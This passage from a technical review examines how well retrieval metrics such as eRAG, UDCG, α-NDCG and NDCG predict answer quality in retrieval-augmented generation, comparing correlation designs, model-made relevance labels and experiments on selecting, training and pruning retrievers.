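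The nugget labels for the short questions are less reliable than those for the reports. TREC never recorded which documents contained which nuggets, so Samuel and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model decide. They acknowledge that this is potentially circular, because the readers use the same model family. They checked the documents in which the model found a nugget against those that human assessors had marked relevant. Precision was 69% and recall 90%. They explain the lower precision by noting that assessors could mark a document relevant even if it contained no nugget, but such documents lower recall, not precision. In 31% of the documents where the model found a required fact, the assessors saw nothing relevant, so either the model or the assessors made many mistakes. The check also doesn't show whether the model matched documents to the right nuggets, which α-NDCG depends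 on.

### From single requests to whole retrieval systems

A developer usually chooses one retriever for all queries, so Samuel and colleagues also averaged each metric over the queries and correlated the averages across the 15 stacks.

| Metric | Reports: one query | Reports: three queries | Reports: Bullet List | Reports: LangGraph | Short questions: one query | Short questions: three queries | Short questions: Bullet List |
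|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-NDCG | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Subtopic recall | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| NDCG, nugget labels | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| NDCG, relevance labels | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

Here relevance NDCG matches or beats α-NDCG in five of the seven columns. One of the five is the one-query report pipeline, where relevance NDCG was nearly useless for single requests. A stack that finds more relevant documents on average also tends to find more distinct facts, so the two kinds of label rank the stacks similarly after averaging.

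These correlations are imprecise because they come from only fifteen stacks. The usual 95% interval is 0.51 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.81, and −0.26 to 0.70 for the correlation of 0.29. The high values also depend heavily on the weakest retrievers. Recalculating the one-query correlations from the published averages without the three BM25 stacks lowers the correlation for α-NDCG from 0.81 to 0.53 on the reports. On the short questions, it falls from 0.69 to 0.06, and the correlation for relevance NDCG falls from 0.69 to −0.13. On short questions, then, both metrics correctly ranked BM25 below modern retrievers but were almost no use for predicting which modern retriever would give the best answers.

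On report requests, the correlation with α-NDCG weakens as the pipeline does more of its own searching, from 0.81 with one query to 0.29 with LangGraph. Extra queries can make up for a poor retriever. With BM25 and no reranker, the answers covered 45% of the nuggets with one query and 57% with Bullet List, while the best stack reached 61% and 64%. LangGraph's answers varied less between stacks than the one-query answers did, but they weren't better overall. The pattern doesn't hold for short questions, where Bullet List has the highest correlations. Samuel and colleagues think that its ten queries there mostly reword the question, because a short question has few separate aspects to cover.

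They repeated the system-level test on WikiVideo, a benchmark with 109,000 videos and 57 topics in which the system writes an article about a news event from videos. They tested five video retrievers, each with and without a reranker, and gave the top ten videos from each setup to the same pipeline, which used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each setup had the same NDCG with relevance labels as with nugget labels, so this benchmark can't show which labels are better.

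The articles' coverage correlated negatively with every retrieval metric, at −0.58 for α-NDCG and −0.68 for NDCG. Their factual accuracy correlated positively with α-NDCG and NDCG, at 0.65 for both. Samuel and colleagues count this as support for their general finding, but they were studying coverage, and the correlation with coverage has the wrong sign. The reranker improved α-NDCG for all five retrievers, yet coverage fell for four of them, by 1.4 to 2.6 points. Coverage was between 86.6% and 90.9% for all ten stacks, which leaves little room for a better retriever to help.

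Their explanation is that the events took place between 2015 and 2023, so the model had almost certainly learned about them in training and used the videos mainly to verify what it knew. They didn't report a closed-book run, which would have shown how much of that coverage the model could supply without videos.

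## What a correlation with answer quality shows

For the one-query report pipeline, Samuel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between relevance NDCG and nugget coverage across single requests, and 0.85 across the 15 retrieval stacks. Both numbers are right because they measure different things. The studies behind eRAG, UDCG and ΔSePer each measured yet another correlation, so their coefficients can't be compared.

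| Metric tested | Each data point | What the metric had to predict |
|---|---|---|
| eRAG | One question, with the 50 passages a fixed retriever returned | The score of the reader's answer |
| UDCG | One of ten randomly drawn five-passage lists for a question | Whether the reader was correct, abstained or was wrong |
| ΔSePer | One question with one passage | The label human annotators gave the passage |
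| Coverage metrics, query level | One question with one of 15 retrieval stacks | The share of nuggets in the answer |
| Coverage metrics, system level | One retrieval stack, averaged over all questions | The average share of nuggets in its answers |

The eRAG test checks whether a metric can predict which questions a given retriever will lead to a good answer on, the UDCG test whether it can pick the best of several lists for one question, and the ΔSePer test whether it can identify the passages people would mark as correct evidence. A developer choosing a retriever wants to know which one gives better answers overall, and only the last row tests that. Salemi and Zamani ran two retrievers but computed the correlations separately for each.

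### The same scores correlated four ways

Suppose a developer tests retrievers A and B on four questions with the same reader and gets these invented scores.

| Question | A: metric | A: answer quality | B: metric | B: answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

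Within each retriever, a higher metric score always goes with a better answer, so Spearman's rho is 1 for both A and B. A study of either retriever alone would make the metric look perfect. Yet A has the higher average score, and its answers are much worse. On every question, A scores higher than B but leads to a worse answer.

This can happen because questions 1 and 2 are easier than 3 and 4 for both retrievers. The metric reflects that difference in difficulty but not the difference between A and B. For example, A might find more relevant passages but also more hard distractors, which a metric built on relevance labels doesn't account for.

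*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists the ways of doing this calculation for metrics that score generated text, such as summaries and translations. It starts from a grid with one row per system and one column per input, and distinguishes four ways of grouping the entries. The table applies them to the example, with retrievers as the systems and questions as the inputs.

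| Grouping | Calculation | Spearman's rho in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Item level | Correlate across questions for each retriever, then average | 1.00 |
| Global | Pool all eight pairs and correlate once | 0.61 |
| Input level | Correlate across retrievers for each question, then average | −1.00 |
| System level | Average over questions, then correlate across retrievers | −1.00 |

The eRAG study uses item-level correlation. Global correlation is the most misleading kind, because a metric can reach 0.61 and still pick the wrong retriever every time. Samuel and colleagues' query-level results are global correlations, computed over 285 points for the report requests (19 requests times 15 stacks). Their 0.56 for α-NDCG therefore mixes differences between requests with differences between stacks. The 15 answers to each request also share its difficulty, so the 285 points carry much less information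 than 285 independent points would.

Gao and colleagues compared 32 metrics on six datasets and found that the choice of grouping changed which metrics looked best. They favour the global grouping with Pearson's r because it separated pairs of metrics most reliably and gave the most stable rankings. But a measure can separate two metrics reliably because one of them is better at identifying easy inputs. The input-level grouping is closer to the decision of which retriever to choose. UDCG's test uses that grouping, but with random lists in place of retrievers. None of the four studies reports it for real retrievers.

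### Metrics that measure the question

In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, Brabant (2026) tested ready-made RAG metrics on a system that answers questions from the business documents of the French telecom company Orange. Two of his colleagues rated the system's answers to 96 questions from 1 to 5. One retrieval metric, claim recall from the RAGChecker library, correlated with the ratings at close to 0.7. He thought this was too high to come from measuring retrieval alone, and suspected that the metric partly captured how hard the question was, or how easily a reader could extract the answer from the passages.

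Brabant imagines a metric that estimates how hard a question is without looking at the system's output. Easy questions get better answers, so the metric would correlate with the ratings, but it would be useless for comparing systems because it would give them all the same score. With only one system in the experiment, he couldn't tell such a metric from a good one, so he recommends testing at least two.

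Translation researchers have built metrics of this kind on purpose. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella and colleagues, 2024) calls them sentinel metrics. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes three entries in the 2024 round of the field's yearly competition. One used only the source text, one only the reference translation and one only the candidate translation. A metric that uses only the source gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so if it does well in a validation study, its result reflects something other than the ability to judge translations.

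A retrieval study could use the reader's closed-book answer as its sentinel. If whether the reader can answer correctly without retrieval predicts answer quality nearly as well as the new metric does, most of the metric's correlation comes from the question rather than the retrieved results. The studies of eRAG, UDCG and the coverage metrics don't report such a baseline. Dai and colleagues instead removed the questions their reader could already answer.

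Brabant also argues that a low correlation is at least a safe reason to reject a metric, even with one system. That is true for predicting individual answers but not for comparing retrievers, because averaging over many questions can reveal a real difference that can't be seen on single questions. Relevance NDCG in the coverage study is an example.

### What a handful of systems can show

A system-level correlation removes the effect of question difficulty, but it leaves few data points. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) gives the standard cautionary example from translation, where BLEU, a word-overlap score, correlated with human ratings above 0.9 across systems but below 0.5 across single sentences. This can happen when a metric gives bad output low scores but doesn't separate average output from good. *Tangled up in BLEU*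 (2020) reports that metrics with correlations as high as 0.9 over a large group of systems may still be unable to rank systems of similar quality, which developers usually need to do.

In Samuel and colleagues' results, a metric's correlation with answer quality can depend heavily on one or two of the 15 retrieval stacks. On the short questions, the GPT-Researcher pipeline with three queries covered 26% of the nuggets when BM25 and the Qwen3 reranker supplied the documents, and between 51% and 62% with each of the other 14 stacks. The researchers cite the low score as evidence that end-to-end evaluation is noisy. Recalculated from their published averages, the correlation for α-NDCG rises from 0.40 to 0.70 without that stack, and falls to 0.19 if plain BM25 is left out as well.

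They also correlated each stack's retrieval scores on one benchmark with the quality of its answers on the other. NDCG with nugget labels, measured on report requests over Chinese, Persian and Russian news, correlated at 0.94 with the coverage of Bullet List's answers to the short English questions. The best metric measured on those short questions correlated at 0.91. The correlation across benchmarks was higher even though one of the five search methods used a different model in each benchmark.

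A metric can therefore have a very high system-level correlation without scoring the lists the language model read. Such a correlation is useful to a developer who has to choose a retriever from public leaderboards, because strong retrievers tend to stay strong across collections. But it is weak evidence that the metric captures how a list affects an answer.

### Ingredients on both sides

The metric and the answer score often share components, and whether that is a problem depends on the component. One test is to imagine a reader model that ignores its passages entirely. If the shared component would still produce a correlation, some of the reported agreement has nothing to do with retrieval.

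eRAG shares three parts with its target: the reader, the reference answers and the answer score. Sharing the reader is mostly legitimate. If a model can't make sense of a table, its eRAG label is 0 and its final answer is wrong, and the metric has correctly detected a property of the retriever's output for that reader. The price is that the result applies only to that reader.

Answers the reader has memorized can also inflate the correlation. Suppose a reader can answer 40 of 100 questions from memory. It answers those 40 correctly from any single passage and from the full list, so their eRAG labels and final scores are all 1. It always gets the other 60 wrong, so theirs are all 0. The correlation across questions is perfect, even if the retriever returns random text. Salemi and Zamani's reader had only 60 million parameters and had probably memorized few answers, so memorization inflates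 their result less than it would for a modern model.

Using the same answer score for the passage labels and the final answers also inflates the correlation, because both contain the same scoring errors. In Trappolini and colleagues' instructions to their relevance judge, one accepted answer to the question about *The Great Gatsby* is "Long Island of 1922". If a reader answers "Long Island", exact match rejects it both when the reader sees one passage and when it sees the whole list. The metric and the target then match, even though a user would have been satisfied with the answer. Reference answers that leave out a correct alternative have the same effect. A researcher can measure the inflation by keeping the eRAG labels and having people, or a different scoring method, grade the final answers.

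UDCG uses the same reader and prompt as the target, which is as defensible as it is for eRAG. It also uses the same relevance labels, because Trappolini and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the list holds a passage labelled relevant. Suppose the imaginary reader knows the answer to a question and gives the same correct answer for all ten lists, five of which hold a relevant passage. The rule counts five of these identical answers as correct and five as incorrect, so the hit ratio predicts the outcome perfectly even though the passages did not affect the answers.

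The rule is meant to keep the retriever from getting credit for what the reader already knows, which is a good purpose. But it makes the target a mixture of answer quality and the relevance labels, which favors every metric built on those labels, including NDCG, precision and UDCG. eRAG doesn't use the labels, so it gets no such advantage. UDCG's lead over NDCG and precision is less affected, because all three have the same advantage.

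In the coverage study, the metric and the target use the same nuggets and the same Llama model. The model wrote the answers and labelled documents for the short questions. It also rewrote the nuggets for those questions as question-and-answer pairs for grading, and a person who checked a sample found them faithful.

### Why eRAG wins one study and loses another

In Salemi and Zamani's study, eRAG correlates with answer quality much more strongly than metrics built on relevance labels do. In Trappolini and colleagues' study, eRAG's correlation averages 0.18, against 0.54 for NDCG. The table gives Spearman's rho for two datasets that both studies use. Its 2024 results are for NDCG on BM25 lists.

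| Labels | Natural Questions, 2024 | Natural Questions, 2025 | TriviaQA, 2024 | TriviaQA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRAG | 0.590 | 0.346 | 0.592 | 0.247 |
| Relevance labels | 0.216 | 0.518 | 0.172 | 0.608 |
| Passage contains the answer string | 0.427 | – | 0.365 | – |

Two things changed between the studies. The relevance labels became much better predictors, and eRAG became much worse.

Better labels probably explain most of the first change, because the 2024 labels covered whole Wikipedia pages and the 2025 labels came from Claude's judgments of single passages. The answer-string labels, which also cover single passages, did about twice as well as the page labels in 2024. The relevance rule in the 2025 target also raised the label-based correlations, by an unknown amount.

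The fall in eRAG has more candidate causes, and the studies differ in all of them at once.

**Answer score.** Salemi and Zamani scored both single-passage answers and final answers with exact match. Trappolini and colleagues used a model judge for final answers but scored single-passage answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference. ROUGE-L can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. If the reference is "Long Island of 1922", the usual balanced version gives the correct reply "Long Island" 0.67 and the wrong reply "Rhode Island of 1922" 0.75. Trappolini and colleagues call ROUGE-L a weak estimator of answer quality.

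But exact match might have done no better. In Dai and colleagues' tests with a chat model, exact match agreed with the passage labels less closely than word overlap did. It suited Salemi and Zamani's 2024 reader because they had trained that model to answer in the dataset's short format.

The 2025 readers were far larger and could answer more questions from memory. When a reader is given an irrelevant passage but answers correctly from memory, eRAG rewards the answer, while the target doesn't count it as correct because the passage is irrelevant. Since the answer isn't an abstention either, the target presumably puts it in the lowest category, with the wrong answers. eRAG would then give a high score to a list that the target puts last.

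This could explain why some eRAG correlations are negative, such as −0.130 for Gemma 4B on PopQA. It would not by itself explain why eRAG's correlation is about 0.34 on Natural Questions and BioASQ but almost exactly 0 on PopQA and NoMIRACL. The average of 0.18 does not show this difference.

The 2025 target also ranks abstentions above wrong answers. Neither eRAG nor NDCG distinguishes between the two, so this ranking gives UDCG an advantage over both, but it doesn't explain why eRAG fell behind NDCG.

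The 2024 study compared different questions, while the 2025 study compared lists for the same question, which holds constant whatever the reader model learned about it in training. Any part of eRAG's original correlation that came from easy questions would disappear in the 2025 design. Trappolini and colleagues also made half of all lists contain a relevant passage, which makes the presence of one unusually informative and so favours label-based metrics.

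The imaginary reader that ignores its passages produces the same reversal. Across questions, eRAG predicts its scores perfectly. Across lists for a known question, eRAG is constant and predicts nothing, while the relevance labels predict the scores perfectly because of the rule. No real reader is that extreme, but the example shows that the two designs could disagree even if the retrieved passages had no effect on the answers.

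The evidence indicates only that labels for whole pages predict a reader's answers poorly, while labels for single passages predict them well when made by a strong model that knows the answer. It doesn't settle whether labels based on the reader's own answers are better or worse than relevance judgments of that quality. Most of the experiment needed to test this requires no new runs of the reader. Someone with Trappolini and colleagues' data could have the same judge regrade the single-passage answers, then compute the correlations with and without the relevance rule. Even that would compare lists for one question, not retrievers.

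### How fine the labels are

Brabant's study is a second, independent case of labels failing because they cover too much text. The Orange system combined BM25 with matching by meaning to search 479 documents, and passed the top five text spans to GPT-3.5. Employees wrote the test questions from the documents and highlighted the words that answered each one. These reference spans were 1 to 202 words long, while the documents averaged 1,112 words and the longest had 14,025.

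He computed recall in two ways. Document-level recall counts a reference span as found if the system retrieved any span from the same document. Word-level recall is the percentage of the words in the reference spans that appear in the five retrieved spans. It matches words by their position in the text, so a retrieved span that uses the same words elsewhere gets no credit. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.35 for word-level recall and 0.05 for document-level recall.

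Both numbers use the same retriever, answers and ratings, so the difference comes from the labels. Under document-level recall, a system gets full credit for retrieving the right document even if it misses the paragraph that matters.

The size of the gap is uncertain. With 96 questions, the usual 95% interval is about 0.16 to 0.51 for the larger correlation and −0.15 to 0.25 for the smaller one. Fifteen of the questions had no answer in the documents, so they had no reference spans to find. Brabant says he chose word-level recall over other standard metrics partly because of its higher correlation, which biases the 0.35 slightly upward. Because the data come from one system, some of the correlation may also reflect questions whose answers are both easy to find and easy to write.

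A correlation of 0.35 is low for a metric that checks whether the reader received the words it needed. Inconsistent rating is not the main cause, because the two raters agreed closely (0.85). The correlation is probably low partly because the scale measured more than correctness. A correct answer that was too long or too short got a 4, although a retriever has little influence over whether GPT-3.5 writes too much. An "I don't know" got a 3 when the documents contained the answer, one point more than a false statement.

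### Labels written by models

Few developers can pay people to highlight the right words, so many have a language model judge the passages. The usual evidence for this practice is that retrieval systems rank in nearly the same order under the model's labels as under human labels. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025) examines how strong that evidence is. It uses submissions to five years of a TREC passage-ranking task, in which people judged the passages for some queries and GPT-4 judged them for others.

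The table gives their results for NDCG. Rank-biased overlap compares two rankings, with most of the weight on the first three or four places, and is 1 when they are identical. The last column shows how many of the pairs of systems with no statistically significant difference under human labels had one under GPT-4's labels, when both tests used the same number of queries.

| Year | Systems | Kendall's tau, whole ranking | Rank-biased overlap | New significant differences |
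|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 36 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 42% |
| 2020 | 59 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 37% |
| 2021 | 63 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 36% |
| 2022 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 45% |
| 2023 | 35 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 67% |

Tau is high every year, but agreement about the best systems ranges from almost perfect to poor. In 2020, the year with the highest tau, the overlap among the top systems was the lowest. With average precision instead of NDCG, the overlap was between 0.11 and 0.52. Some systems moved by more than 40 places. As with BLEU, agreement across a wide range of systems is weak evidence of agreement about the few that a developer would consider using.

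Otero and colleagues conclude that models can't yet replace people for making reference labels. Their design doesn't fully support this, because GPT-4 and people judged different queries. Two sets of human labels on different queries would disagree about the top places too, and Otero and colleagues didn't measure by how much. A difference that is significant only under GPT-4's labels may be real, since a test on about 50 queries misses many real differences.

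Otero and colleagues' warning applies more to judges that grade a passage from the question alone than to judges that see the accepted answers, like the one in the UDCG study. A developer without reference answers can only use a judge that grades from the question alone.

### Which answers count as good

The answer-quality score can be as unreliable as the retrieval metric being compared with it. Dai and colleagues found that their entailment model agreed well with people about which answers match the reference, but other scorers were weaker. On the same ten sets of answers, BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their numerical representations, had F1 scores between 75% and 91% and did worse than plain string matching on every set. Auto-J, a model trained as a judge, had F1 scores between 58% and 83%. A retrieval metric validated against a weak answer score may correlate poorly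 with it even if the metric is good, or correlate well because both make the same mistakes.

The choice of score can also change which system comes out best. *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* (Yang and Wu, 2026) reports on ten variants of one system entered in a shared evaluation with 47 questions. The organisers supplied ten candidate documents for each question, so the variants differed only in how they split, ranked and selected text from those documents. The variant that scored best against reference answers and nuggets used a small neural model to choose the final sentences. Yang and Wu also ran a language-model judge themselves, and it gave its highest average score to a variant with no reranking.

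Yang and Wu treat the organisers' evaluation as the main result and their own judge as a diagnostic, but a researcher validating a retrieval metric on these ten variants would first have to choose which ranking to use. As a useful precaution, their entry included two variants with identical settings under different names, so any gap between those two scores measures how much of the difference between the others could be noise.

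## Using the scores to choose and train retrievers

A retrieval metric is worth computing only if it leads to better decisions. Developers use retrieval scores in four ways, and a metric can work for one and fail for another:

- **Ranking** puts many retrievers in order, as a leaderboard does.
- **Selection** picks one retriever to deploy, and the choice has to hold up on questions that played no part in making it.
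- **Prediction** uses a retrieval score to estimate how good the answers to new questions will be.
- **Training** uses the scores as feedback to improve a retriever or another component.

Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026), in *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, tested one kind of label, answer support, in all four uses. Models assign this label without running the reader. Gemma 3 27B splits a passage into separate claims, and GPT-4.1 grades from 0 to 3 how well those claims answer the question. A grade of 2 or 3 means the passage supports an answer. The study tests whether a label closer to what readers need leads to better decisions. It doesn't directly test eRAG or UDCG, because the grade is the same for every reader.

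### Ranking retrievers with a stricter label

Ghosh and colleagues regraded only the passages that the original assessors had judged relevant. A passage kept its original grade if it supported an answer and dropped to 0 if it didn't. The share of these passages that kept their grade was 63.4% on SciFact (scientific claims), 43.4% on TREC-COVID (pandemic research) and 18.6% on NFCorpus (medical questions).

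They then scored ten or eleven systems on each of five collections by NDCG over the top ten results, using the old labels and then the new ones. Removing labels can by itself change how the systems rank, so they also deleted the same number of relevance labels at random, 100,000 times, and counted how often this reordered the systems as much as the new labels did.

| Collection | Tau between old and new ranking | Pairs of systems that swapped | Probability under random removal | Exposure gap |
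|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 0.38 | 14 of 45 | 0.02 | 33.9 points |
| SciFact | 0.56 | 10 of 45 | 0.31 | 5.5 points |
| TREC passage ranking 2019 | 0.64 | 10 of 55 | 0.48 | 5.4 points |
| NFCorpus | 0.73 | 6 of 45 | 0.11 | 7.1 points |
| TREC passage ranking 2020 | 0.75 | 7 of 55 | 0.21 | 5.3 points |

The ranking changed on all five collections, and the top system changed on four of them. But only the change on TREC-COVID was larger than random removal would usually produce. That result is modest evidence, because at least one of five such tests would reach p = 0.024 by chance about 12% of the time.

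The exposure figures in the last column are a better reason to believe the TREC-COVID result. A system's exposure is the share of its original score that came from passages the stricter label rejects. On TREC-COVID it was 47.5% for the retriever Contriever and 13.6% for SPLADE-v3, so the stricter label penalised Contriever far more. NFCorpus lost 81% of its relevance labels, but the loss affected all systems about equally and changed their order less. The number of labels that change is therefore a poor guide to whether a ranking will change.

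Ghosh and colleagues also repeated the regrading with three different model judges, and the ranking changed in all 15 combinations of judge and collection. This adds little, since random removal reorders systems too. A changed ranking also isn't necessarily better, and the only way to tell is to check the readers' answers.

### Selecting one retriever

Ghosh and colleagues ran that test on the TREC 2025 RAG track. Its assessors had judged 22 topics, and the researchers set aside four for choosing a prompt, which left 18. They took one submission from each of 11 teams and had Gemma 3 27B answer every topic from each team's passages. Qwen3-30B scored each answer by the share of vital nuggets it fully supported, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same answers as a check.

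The new labels may rank systems better than the original ones. Kendall's tau between the systems' NDCG and their answer quality rose from 0.24 to 0.35 with Qwen and to 0.42 with Claude. Of the 55 pairs among the 11 systems, the original labels put about 34 in the right order, and the new ones put about 37 or 39. The confidence intervals for both improvements include zero.

To test selection, Ghosh and colleagues divided the topics into five groups. For each group, they chose the retriever with the highest average NDCG on the other four groups, once with each kind of label. They then compared the answers that the two chosen retrievers led to on the group left out. The table shows how much better the answers were when they chose the retriever using the new labels.

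| Prompt given to the reader | Judge of the answers | Change in answer quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Qwen | −0.007 | −0.062 to +0.050 |
| Standard | Claude | +0.002 | −0.024 to +0.026 |
| Broad coverage | Qwen | +0.058 | +0.020 to +0.107 |
| Broad coverage | Claude | +0.032 | +0.007 to +0.059 |

Under both prompts, the reader had to use only the supplied passages and cite them. Under the broad-coverage prompt, it also had to include more distinct facts and any disagreement between passages. With the standard prompt, the new labels gave no gain, even though they led to a different choice of retriever in four of the five groups.

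The new labels helped only with the broad-coverage prompt, which is a weak reason for developers to use the two together. Ghosh and colleagues had made the standard prompt their main condition because the broad-coverage prompt lowered coverage of vital nuggets by 2.7 points on the four topics set aside. The intervals for the two prompts also overlap, so some of the contrast may be noise.

### Predicting the answers to new questions

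Ghosh and colleagues next fitted linear models that predict answer quality from NDCG with the original labels, NDCG with the new labels, or both. They trained each model on 17 topics and tested it on the remaining one. They measured the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

With the standard prompt and Qwen as judge, R² was −0.073 for the original labels, −0.080 for the new ones and −0.080 for both together. Repeating the test with two prompts, two answer judges and five combinations of reader and labelling model gave 60 models in total, all with a negative R². Even with curved relationships, at most five of 60 models had an R² above zero, and none exceeded 0.007.

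This is a harder test than choosing a retriever, which only requires ranking them in the right order. The models also had no information about how difficult a new topic was, so they couldn't explain differences between topics. Even so, if better lists had reliably led to better answers within a topic, R² should have been slightly above zero.

### Two judges, two conclusions

In the last experiment, Ghosh and colleagues changed the passages the reader received. They took the passages returned by the retriever that scored best on the original labels, removed those that didn't support an answer, and filled the gaps with supporting passages from further down the list, up to 20 passages or 12,000 tokens. For comparison, they removed similar passages at random, in 20 different ways per topic.

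Two people checked 107 passages without seeing the models' grades. They accepted all 16 passages that three model judges had unanimously accepted, but they found useful evidence in 10 or 11 of the 14 that the judges had unanimously rejected, so the label discards a lot of good evidence. They judged 14 of 15 passages useful among those that only the filter kept, and 11 or 12 of 15 among those that only random removal kept. That difference of two or three passages could easily be chance, though Ghosh and colleagues treat it as confirmation that the filter improved the evidence.

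Only Qwen scored the answers higher with the filter than with random removal. The difference was 0.029 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.052), and Qwen's scores were higher on 13 of the 18 topics. Claude's scores for the same answers differed by −0.0003, with eight topics better, nine worse and one tied. The judges agreed on only eight topics about whether the filter had helped. A developer using only one judge would have adopted or dropped the filter depending on which judge it was.

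Ghosh and colleagues call this pattern the validity-composition problem. Showing that a measure is good for one purpose doesn't show that it is good for the next step built on it, so each step needs its own test. In their chain, a label that identifies better evidence may not produce a better ranking of retrievers, a better ranking may not lead to a better choice of retriever, and better evidence may not lead to better answers. The idea comes from research on educational and psychological testing, which treats validity as a property of a particular use of a score.

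The study is too small to show that the steps fail in general. The main selection result, −0.007, is compatible with anything from a loss of six points to a gain of five. The selection, prediction and filtering experiments share the same 18 topics, so an unusual set of topics would affect all of them. The results are evidence that an improvement at one step can't be taken for granted, but weaker evidence that answer support is useless.

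A developer can repeat the selection test by choosing a retriever with the metric on some questions and checking the answers on others. This requires end-to-end scores for every candidate, which the developer could use directly to pick the retriever with the best answers. The test is therefore most useful for someone who expects to compare many more retrievers later and wants to know whether the metric, which takes less computation, is good enough to choose among them.

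### Training on the reader's confidence

Ghosh and colleagues also tried using their labels to train a small reranker. They split irrelevant passages into those with no supporting evidence and those with partial evidence, then either balanced the two kinds or gave the second kind more weight. On three collections, the change in NDCG compared with ordinary training was between −0.004 and +0.007, and every interval included zero. This is a narrow test, because the labels affected only which irrelevant passages the reranker saw and how much they counted. They also evaluated the reranker by its ranking, not by a reader's answers.

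Hua and colleagues had more success with GROGU, their score for how confident documents make the reader. They trained a query rewriter, a model that turns a follow-up question in a conversation, such as "when did he leave?", into one that a search engine can handle. An existing method, RetPO, has GPT-4 write 25 versions of each question and prefers those that rank a known relevant passage highest. Hua and colleagues replaced the relevance label with the reader:

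1. Retrieve ten documents with each version of the question.
2. Have the reader answer from each set of documents, and compute GROGU.
3. Train the rewriter to imitate the version with the highest score.
4. Train it further to prefer that version to the one with the lowest score, after discarding the half of the pairs with the smallest gaps.

The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o mini judged correct on two sets of conversational questions. The same model served as rewriter and reader. "Random" is a rewriter trained to imitate randomly chosen rewrites by GPT-4o, and ANCE is a retriever that matches by meaning.

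| Reader and retriever | TopiOCQA: untrained | TopiOCQA: random | TopiOCQA: GROGU | QReCC: untrained | QReCC: random | QReCC: GROGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, BM25 | 48.8 | 52.4 | 56.2 | 51.4 | 56.0 | 60.5 |
| Phi-4, BM25 | 56.4 | 57.2 | 65.8 | 59.2 | 58.1 | 62.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ANCE | 54.3 | 60.2 | 60.7 | 50.4 | 55.7 | 58.3 |
| Phi-4, ANCE | 66.7 | 66.2 | 70.1 | 57.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |

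Gains over the untrained rewriter range from 2.5 to 9.4 points, and the largest is for Phi-4 with BM25 on TopiOCQA. Gains over random versions are a fairer measure of what GROGU contributes, and they range from 0.5 to 8.6 points.

GROGU scores are noisy on single questions, but training on them still worked. Discarding the pairs with the closest scores removes many of the most likely mistakes, and the remaining errors partly cancel across thousands of examples. Errors have much less chance to cancel when the scores are used to choose one retriever from a handful.

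The experiment doesn't show that the reader's confidence is a better training signal than relevance labels. The rewriters trained with GROGU had a lower MRR than RetPO in three of the four combinations of retriever and dataset, though RetPO used a different model, Llama 2 7B. Hua and colleagues didn't report answer accuracy for a rewriter trained with relevance labels.

### Information Gain Pruning

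Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More for RAG*, use the reader's confidence to decide which passages to put in the prompt. Their method, Information Gain Pruning, first measures the reader's average uncertainty over an answer of up to 32 tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. The information gain of a passage is how much this uncertainty falls when the reader sees that passage:

$$IG(d, q) = NU(q) - NU(q \mid d)$$

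Here $NU(q)$ is the uncertainty without any passage, and $NU(q \mid d)$ is the uncertainty with passage $d$. The method sorts the passages by information gain and drops those below a threshold, so a prompt with room for five passages may get only two, or none.

With up to five BM25 passages and a threshold of 0.05, average F1 (word overlap with the reference answers) over five question-answering datasets rose from 0.288 to 0.322, and the final prompt was 76% shorter. This reduction excludes the scoring, which runs the reader once without passages and once for each candidate.

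Song and colleagues argue that NDCG is a poor guide to answer quality and compare the two on 2,724 questions from Natural Questions. They used Qwen2.5-7B as the reader and started every method from the same five BM25 passages.

| Method | NDCG, one passage | F1, one passage | NDCG, up to five | F1, up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order | 0.052 | 0.176 | 0.082 | 0.230 |
| BGE reranker | 0.090 | 0.217 | 0.100 | 0.231 |
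| Cross-encoder reranker | 0.092 | 0.221 | 0.101 | 0.230 |
| Reader asked "is this relevant?" | 0.054 | 0.191 | 0.083 | 0.231 |
| Probability of the question given the passage | 0.059 | 0.190 | 0.085 | 0.233 |
| Pruning, threshold 0 | 0.072 | 0.240 | 0.084 | 0.254 |
| Pruning, threshold 0.05 | 0.042 | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.268 |

The stricter pruning method has the lowest NDCG but the best answers in both settings. Spearman's rho between NDCG and F1 across the seven methods, calculated from the published figures, is 0.11 with one passage and −0.54 with up to five.

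These correlations depend heavily on the two pruning methods. Without them, rho for one passage is 0.9, so among methods that always supply a passage, those that ranked passages better by relevance also tended to produce better answers. With five passages, the other methods gave the reader the same five passages in a different order. Their F1 scores differ by less than 0.004, so there was almost no difference in answer quality for NDCG to predict. The comparison shows that NDCG doesn't account for the benefit of leaving passages out, but it doesn't show that NDCG fails to identify the better passage.

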